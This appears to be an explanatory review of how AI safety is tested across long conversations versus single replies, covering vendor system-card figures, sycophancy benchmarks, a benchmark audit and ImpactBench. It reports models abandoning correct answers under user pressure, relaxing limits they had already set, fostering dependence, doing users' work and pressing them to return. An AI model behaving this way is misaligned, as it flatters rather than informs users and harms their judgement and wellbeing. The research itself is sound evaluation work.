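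Anthropic runs the tests on both the bare model, which other companies build on, and the claude.ai chatbot. The chatbot has a system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before the conversation) that includes advice on safety.

| Fable 5.1 | Single replies that were harmless | Conversations that were appropriate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, bare model | 99.3% (± 0.34) | 60% (± 14) |
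| Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai | 100% | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety, bare model | 99.9% (± 0.15) | 84% (± 6) |
| Child safety, claude.ai | 99.98% (± 0.05) | 100% |

The two tests use different requests and different standards, so the drop from 99.3% to 60% is not due to conversation alone. A longer conversation also gives the system more chances to fail, but that explains only a little of the drop. If each reply had an independent 99.3% chance of passing, a conversation with ten replies would still pass 93% of the time.

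The two kinds of test may rank models differently. Of the five Claude models in the comparison, Mythos 5 had the best score for single replies about suicide and self-harm (99.67%) and the worst for conversations (54%). The margins of error overlap, so these rankings could be due to chance.

Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations and found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The second fault can appear only in a conversation with more than one reply. In a new set of tests on political influence campaigns, the simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. There are 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and partial help towards a harmful result counts as a failure.

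Anthropic has separately tested whether Claude can change course in real conversations that have already drifted in a worrying direction. Supplying the conversation history often protects a model from its own earlier mistakes, but here it makes the test harder because the model starts in a conversation that is going badly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests about self-harm and violence in which the danger usually isn't clear from any single message. In its safety tests, OpenAI mainly measures the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within its policies. Separate tests for users under 18 cover emotional reliance on the chatbot. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all of these tests. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's description of its conversation tests gives the number of turns, so it's unclear whether the tests cover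 the long sessions that OpenAI warned about.

OpenAI has reported progress on longer conversations, but its figures are hard to interpret. According to The Decoder, OpenAI described an updated GPT-5 as more than 95% reliable in long, challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) later reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A rate above 95% can't rise by half, so the later figures must come from a harder test or a model that started lower. Without the starting rates, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

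### Giving way to repeated disagreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy. *SPINE* (2026) measures it under sustained pressure, checking every five turns whether a model has collapsed, meaning that it has abandoned a correct position. A model that starts with a wrong answer doesn't count as having collapsed. Every model tested collapsed in a larger share of conversations as the number of turns increased. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed least among the commercial models.

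Models that resisted well were also more likely to return to the right position after partly giving in. A test that stops after one challenge would not show whether a model gives in later or recovers.

Even one challenge from the user can lead a model to change its answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", which gave them no new information, and 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false. OpenAI's o3, the best reasoning model in the single-turn version, gave up a correct answer in 18% of trials.

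An experiment with newer models separates the effect of disagreement from that of conversation length. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave AI agents opposing positions on a contested policy issue. When the agents discussed it with each other, those using GPT-4.1 stayed in separate camps and those using Claude Sonnet 5 partly did, but those using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned their camps. Length can't explain this, because agents from five models, each tested alone, all kept their assigned sides for 20 rounds. However, the experiment didn't involve human users, and changing position on a contested issue is not necessarily a fault.

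Pressure over several turns can produce less sycophancy than pressure in a single turn. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examined the written reasoning of models that answer questions about images. Sycophantic reasoning was more common under multi-turn pressure on one question set, PathVQA, but less common on the others. For Grok 4.2, the odds of such reasoning were about 41 times higher under single-turn pressure.

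Scoring can also hide differences in how models respond. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) criticises multi-turn tests that record only whether a model changed its answer, because a model can hold its position in very different ways. *FIGS* (2026) scores sympathy for a user's worry separately from agreement with an unsupported claim. Someone who believes their neighbours are spying on them may need sympathy without agreement.

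### An audit of 16 benchmarks

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) checked what 16 well-known benchmarks measure. Two trained coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight features of interaction, including whether success depends on earlier turns.

| Score for multi-turn context | Meaning | Number of benchmarks | Share |
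|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single turn only | 9 | 56% |
| 1 | Several turns, but success depends only weakly on earlier ones | 3 | 19% |
| 2 | The model must keep track of earlier turns | 4 | 25% |

The four evaluations with the top score are MT-Bench, τ-bench, CURATe (which tests whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about the user) and Common Ground (a puzzle that two partners solve together). Using multi-turn data was not enough to earn points. Rifts, for example, draws on real conversations but scored 0 because it grades only the next turn.

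These shares are weak evidence about safety tests in particular, because Vishwarupe and colleagues chose the benchmarks and included general exams such as MMLU-Pro. A top score also doesn't mean that a benchmark could detect a slow change, since MT-Bench received one with only two turns.

They mainly argue that a model's behaviour also depends on the system around it. They imagine two medical chatbots built on the same model. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other must first ask about the patient's other medicines and allergies. A test of the model alone can't distinguish the two chatbots. In a real example from Anthropic, the system prompt on claude.ai raised the same model's score on suicide and self-harm conversations from 60% to 94%.

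Vishwarupe and colleagues tested the idea on 180 transcripts from three models. One system prompt told the model to state its uncertainty and assumptions and suggest ways to check its answer. This prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping users verify answers from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33, so a safeguard that works for one model may do nothing for another. The experiment didn't score the use of earlier turns, so it supports the argument about system prompts better than any claim about long conversations.

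### Six turns with a simulated user

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how chatbots affect the people who use them. They turned 26 benchmarks, some newly submitted by experts, into 809 criteria. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as undermining users' other relationships.

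Each criterion has three scenarios, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns. Its messages adapt to the replies but serve set aims at certain points, such as pressing for a direct answer. Testing ten chatbots this way produced 48,540 conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna classified each one by whether the behaviour had occurred.

The chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The table gives the results for six of the chatbots and shows psychological harms, such as discouraging independent thought, in a separate column.

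| Model | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided | Psychological harms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% | 51.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

The models differ much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. The gap between the two columns is harder to interpret, because a desirable behaviour generally has to appear only once, while a harmful one must never appear. If a behaviour has a 20% chance of appearing in each of six replies, it will appear at least once in 74% of conversations, so the model would score 74% if the behaviour was desirable and 26% if it was harmful. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also caution that the gap does not prove harm is harder to avoid.

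Some of the weakest results concerned learning and dependence. Models avoided harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of conversations about learning and skills, where they often did the user's work. They avoided it in 35.0% on the criteria for emotional dependence. They avoided inviting the user to continue or come back only 1.7% of the time.

Testing only the first or last reply in a conversation can miss a fault that appears in between. In one conversation, a user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help choosing between a secure job and one in another city. Terra first suggested a way to compare them. When the user became frustrated and demanded an answer, it told them to turn down the offer. When questioned, it admitted that it had sounded too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs.

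The scenarios are stress tests, so the failure rates do not estimate how often these failures happen in ordinary use. The scenarios also have no single-turn version for comparison.

To check the judge, 19 outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the criteria. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. Only four criteria had more than one reviewer, and each of those had nine conversations, so this result probably rests on 36 conversations. The experts did not agree closely on those four criteria, with alphas from 0.121 to 0.538. They considered the example conversations an adequate test of the criterion in 20 of 33 assessments and were unsure in ten.

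The judge was also one of the ten chatbots. It came second on both measures, behind another GPT-5.6 model, and a check this small can't rule out favouritism. All ten models failed every conversation on one set of harmful behaviours, which involved interfering in users' plans. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to re-examine the scoring before blaming the models.

### Can six turns stand for weeks of use?

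Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations cannot represent slow processes such as growing dependence, changes of belief or the loss of skills. A six-turn test can show that a chatbot keeps inviting the user back, but it cannot show whether a real person would then see less of their friends, because a simulated user has no social life.

A short test can also miss slow changes in a model's behavior. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers told three models to adopt a cold persona and followed them for 100 turns. All three became warmer and more human-like. DeepSeek's score for empathic language rose by 0.82. If the change was steady, the score would have risen by only about 0.05 in the first six turns, which would be easy to mistake for noise.

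Over weeks of use, a person also has many separate conversations with a system, and a request in one may look dangerous only in light of another. OpenAI therefore now keeps short, temporary notes on serious warning signs. It reports that its changes improved safe responses across several conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but it again doesn't give the starting rates.

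A failure within six turns is still useful evidence, since it shows that a fairly brief exchange can produce the behaviour. A pass is much weaker evidence that the model is safe for a user who returns every evening. Longer simulations would help detect drift in the model, but only studies that follow real people can measure dependence or lost skills.

### The case for testing single replies

Single-reply tests are cheap enough to run across many topics, languages and models. Anthropic's test of harmful requests spans 16 policy areas and seven languages. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies and found that every one gave more support than opposition to what the user was already inclined to do. It found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Repeating this comparison with long conversations and human judges would be very expensive.

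Single-reply tests also detect small differences. The bare Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of this gap to questions about illegal drugs. A conversation test with a margin of error of 14 points could not have detected the gap. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, reducing it from 14 points to one would take almost 200 times as many conversations.

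Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that single-reply tests are useful and often necessary, but object to treating a good score as proof that a deployed system is safe. These tests make a sensible first screen. A model that gives dangerous instructions in its first reply has already failed, so developers can save the slower conversation tests for models that pass.
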